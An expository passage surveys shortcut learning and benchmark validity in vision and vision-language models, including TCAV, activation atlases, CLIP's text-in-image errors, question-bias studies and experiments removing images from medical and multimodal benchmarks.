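Using TCAV, Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for the label "zebra", as expected, but also that "female" mattered for "apron" and "East Asian" for "ping-pong ball". Neither concept is part of what the label means, though both could help a model classify photographs from the web. The researchers also tested networks when they knew whether each relied on the picture or on a caption printed across it. TCAV's results matched the known answer, while people who looked at heatmaps did little better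 than guessing.

TCAV can test only the concepts that somebody thinks of, which limits its use against unknown shortcuts.

### Predicting mistakes from an atlas

In 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues published the activation atlas, which does not require a list of concepts. They took a million photographs, recorded the activity of one layer of GoogLeNet at one random position in each, and arranged the records on a map so that similar ones lay close together. They averaged the records in each small area and used feature visualisation to draw each average. The map shows what the layer distinguishes, with regions for fur, faces, buildings and so on.

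The atlas also shows which regions favour one label over another. When the researchers compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", one of the patterns that favoured "scuba diver" looked like a steam locomotive, perhaps because a locomotive's metal cylinders resemble air tanks. They predicted that pasting a steam train into a photograph of a snorkeller would change the label to "scuba diver", and it did. Adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", possibly because red stitching on white resembles a shark's mouth.

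These tests follow the same logic as pasting the horse tag onto a sports car, except that the researchers found the association inside the network before they had seen any mistake it caused.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI studied CLIP using feature visualisation and images that strongly activated its neurons. They found neurons that responded to the same subject in very different forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". This looked like progress beyond surface patterns, since a photograph of a spider and the written word share no texture or outline.

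Writing could activate the same neurons in CLIP as the thing it referred to, which suggested a way to mislead the model. CLIP labelled a green apple correctly, but when the researchers stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on it, the model chose "iPod" with a probability above 99%. Dollar signs drawn over a picture of a poodle made it answer "piggy bank".

Whether this is a shortcut depends on the intended rule. Text in an image is often good evidence of what its caption says, so reading is part of the task CLIP was trained on. Relying on that text becomes a fault when someone uses the model to name objects. The discovery also complicates the argument about concepts. A neuron that responds to a subject in photographs, drawings and writing seems closer to representing a concept than one that detects fur, but it also left CLIP unable to distinguish an object from its written name.

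### From one score to several

Evaluation changed alongside these methods. D'Amour and colleagues found that identically trained networks differed under unusual conditions, and recommended stress tests, which check a model separately for each requirement that the usual test does not measure. Other researchers asked for results by subgroup. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that labelled faces as male or female. The error rate was at most 0.8% for men with lighter skin but reached 34.7% for women with darker skin. The next year, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents in which developers would report a model's results for different groups and conditions.

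Deborah Raji and colleagues made a more basic criticism in 2021. They argued that ImageNet and similar benchmarks had come to stand for general abilities, such as visual understanding, that no fixed set of images could represent. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test can lack construct validity even if its scores are precise and repeatable. Raji and colleagues wanted researchers to keep using benchmarks, but to make narrower claims from them and use other kinds of evaluation as well.

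*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) examined whether exams measure the same ability in models as in people. It tested 12 configurations of GPT-5.2 and Claude models on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best got 94.8% of 839 questions right. If the exams measured the same ability in both, and models simply had more of it, the questions that were hard for people should also have been the hardest for models. In a simulation of that case, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models was 0.63, but the actual correlation was 0.40. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón concluded that a model's score is not equivalent to a person's as evidence of competence. However, the models made few mistakes, so there is limited evidence of which questions were hard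 for them.

### Questions that give away the answer

Vision-language models need a further check, because a question can contain a shortcut. In VQA, a benchmark from 2015, programs answer written questions about photographs. Yash Goyal and colleagues reported in 2017 that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was the right answer to 39% of those beginning "How many". A program that always answered "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" would be right 87% of the time, since people seldom ask about things that are not in the photograph.

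Researchers responded by collecting a second, similar photograph for many of the questions, chosen so that the answer was different. A program that ignored the image would then get at least one of each pair wrong. Existing models did much worse on this balanced version, which shows that they had relied heavily on the wording of the questions.

Language models have since made this problem harder to remove, because they know far more than the most common answer to a type of question. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish general knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, from patterns peculiar to one benchmark. To measure these patterns, they trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four fifths of a benchmark and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth.

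On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video, this training raised the text-only model's score by 17.9 points. The answer to over half of the benchmark's counting questions was "2". On MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images, the training made almost no difference, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute most of that success to knowledge from GPT-4o's earlier training.

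Such patterns can also make a model's visual ability seem to improve. After a video model was trained on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points when it could see the videos and by 18.8 points when it could not.

### Scores with no image supplied

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 removed the images from tests of leading models. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5's accuracy on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) fell only from 80.9% to 67.6%. Many of these questions describe the patient in words, so a good doctor might also do well without the image. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image, and GPT-5 still got 37.7% of them right without it.

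*VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese-language benchmark, reports that commercial models averaged 51.5% accuracy without the visual evidence. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found that, without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

That last figure overstates how much the models could do without images, because it gives them credit for guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) proposes a correction:

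share kept = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance).

For one small model, the uncorrected shares on two benchmarks were almost the same, 0.83 and 0.85, but the corrected shares were 0.27 and 0.66. The table applies the same formula to published results from the other studies.

| Model and test | With images | Without images | Chance | Share kept | Share kept, corrected |
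| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, 175 NEJM questions | 66.3% | 37.7% | 20% | 57% | 38% |
| Commercial models, VMMU | 72.7% | 51.5% | 25.9% | 71% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 71% | 57% |

The corrected shares are still large, especially for MMMU-Pro, whose designers had removed questions that earlier text-only models could answer. But the correction weakens one of Asadi and colleagues' main claims, that every model scored more points without images than it gained from them. GPT-5.1 scored 47.9 points on MMMU-Pro without images, but guessing accounts for 25 of those. The remaining 22.9 are fewer than the 28.1 that images added. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, such as the radiology set VQA-RAD, the claim would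 hold even for a model that guessed without images and was almost perfect with them.

Other benchmarks depend more on their images. Models lost 34 to 61 points when the images were removed from the benchmark introduced in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, reports that text alone is not enough for many of its questions. Its developers examined 60 questions that GPT-5 Mini had answered without the image. Some stated most of the necessary facts in words, and others had wrong options that were easy to rule out.

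### A text-only model that beat radiologists

In one experiment, Asadi and colleagues used ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only language model on the benchmark's public questions and answers. On held-back questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The result shows that the wording of the questions and options contains enough clues for a high score. It does not show that the model knows more about X-rays than the radiologists, because the model had studied more than half a million of the benchmark's questions and they had not. Other models' high scores on ReXVQA are therefore weak evidence that they can read X-rays, much as the BagNets' scores showed that ImageNet is a weak test of whether a model uses overall shape.

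To make a fairer test, Asadi and colleagues ran three models without images and removed every question that any of them got right. This left about a quarter of MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. The method also discards many good questions, because three models guessing independently among four options would eliminate 58% of a benchmark even if every question required the image. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is worse than guessing. This may be because it had answered all of these questions incorrectly without the images, so it would fail whenever it gave the same answer after seeing them.

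Gu and colleagues tested more directly whether models base their answers on the image. For 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The new images may have been harder to interpret, but GPT-5 changed to the new answer about half the time, so it evidently used many of them.

### Describing an image that is not there

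Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions, such as which type of fracture was visible in an X-ray, and sent them to models without any image. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time instead of reporting that there was no image. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it named diseases much more often than it called the patient healthy. If an upload failed, a doctor might see a plausible report that didn't mention the missing image.

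GPT-5.1 scored lower on most kinds of question when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so benchmark designers who check their questions this way may miss some that models can answer from the text alone. In *JMed48k* (2026), however, GPT-5 refused to answer hundreds of questions from Japanese medical licensing exams when the image was missing. Told to guess anyway, it got 25.0% of them right, close to the 20% expected by chance, so it did need the image for the questions it had refused.

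Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the invented descriptions to the training loss. They prove that the best model that ignores the image has an average loss higher than the best model overall by exactly

*H*(answer | question) − *H*(answer | question, image),

where *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, looking at the image can reduce the average loss by 0.69. If the wording makes "yes" 90% likely, looking can reduce it by only 0.33, and at 99% by 0.06. Training then gives the model little reason to use the image, much as a strong shortcut leaves little reason to learn another cue. Ordinary training data also contain no missing images, so the loss never penalises a model for describing one.

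Ahmed and colleagues added blank and mismatched images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct answer. Before this training, the ten models they tested answered as if they had the right image in 45% to 88% of such cases. Afterwards, they did so in 3% to 18%. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also made models refuse some questions that came with the correct image. Across four training runs of one model, it refused 3.5% to 25% of these questions.
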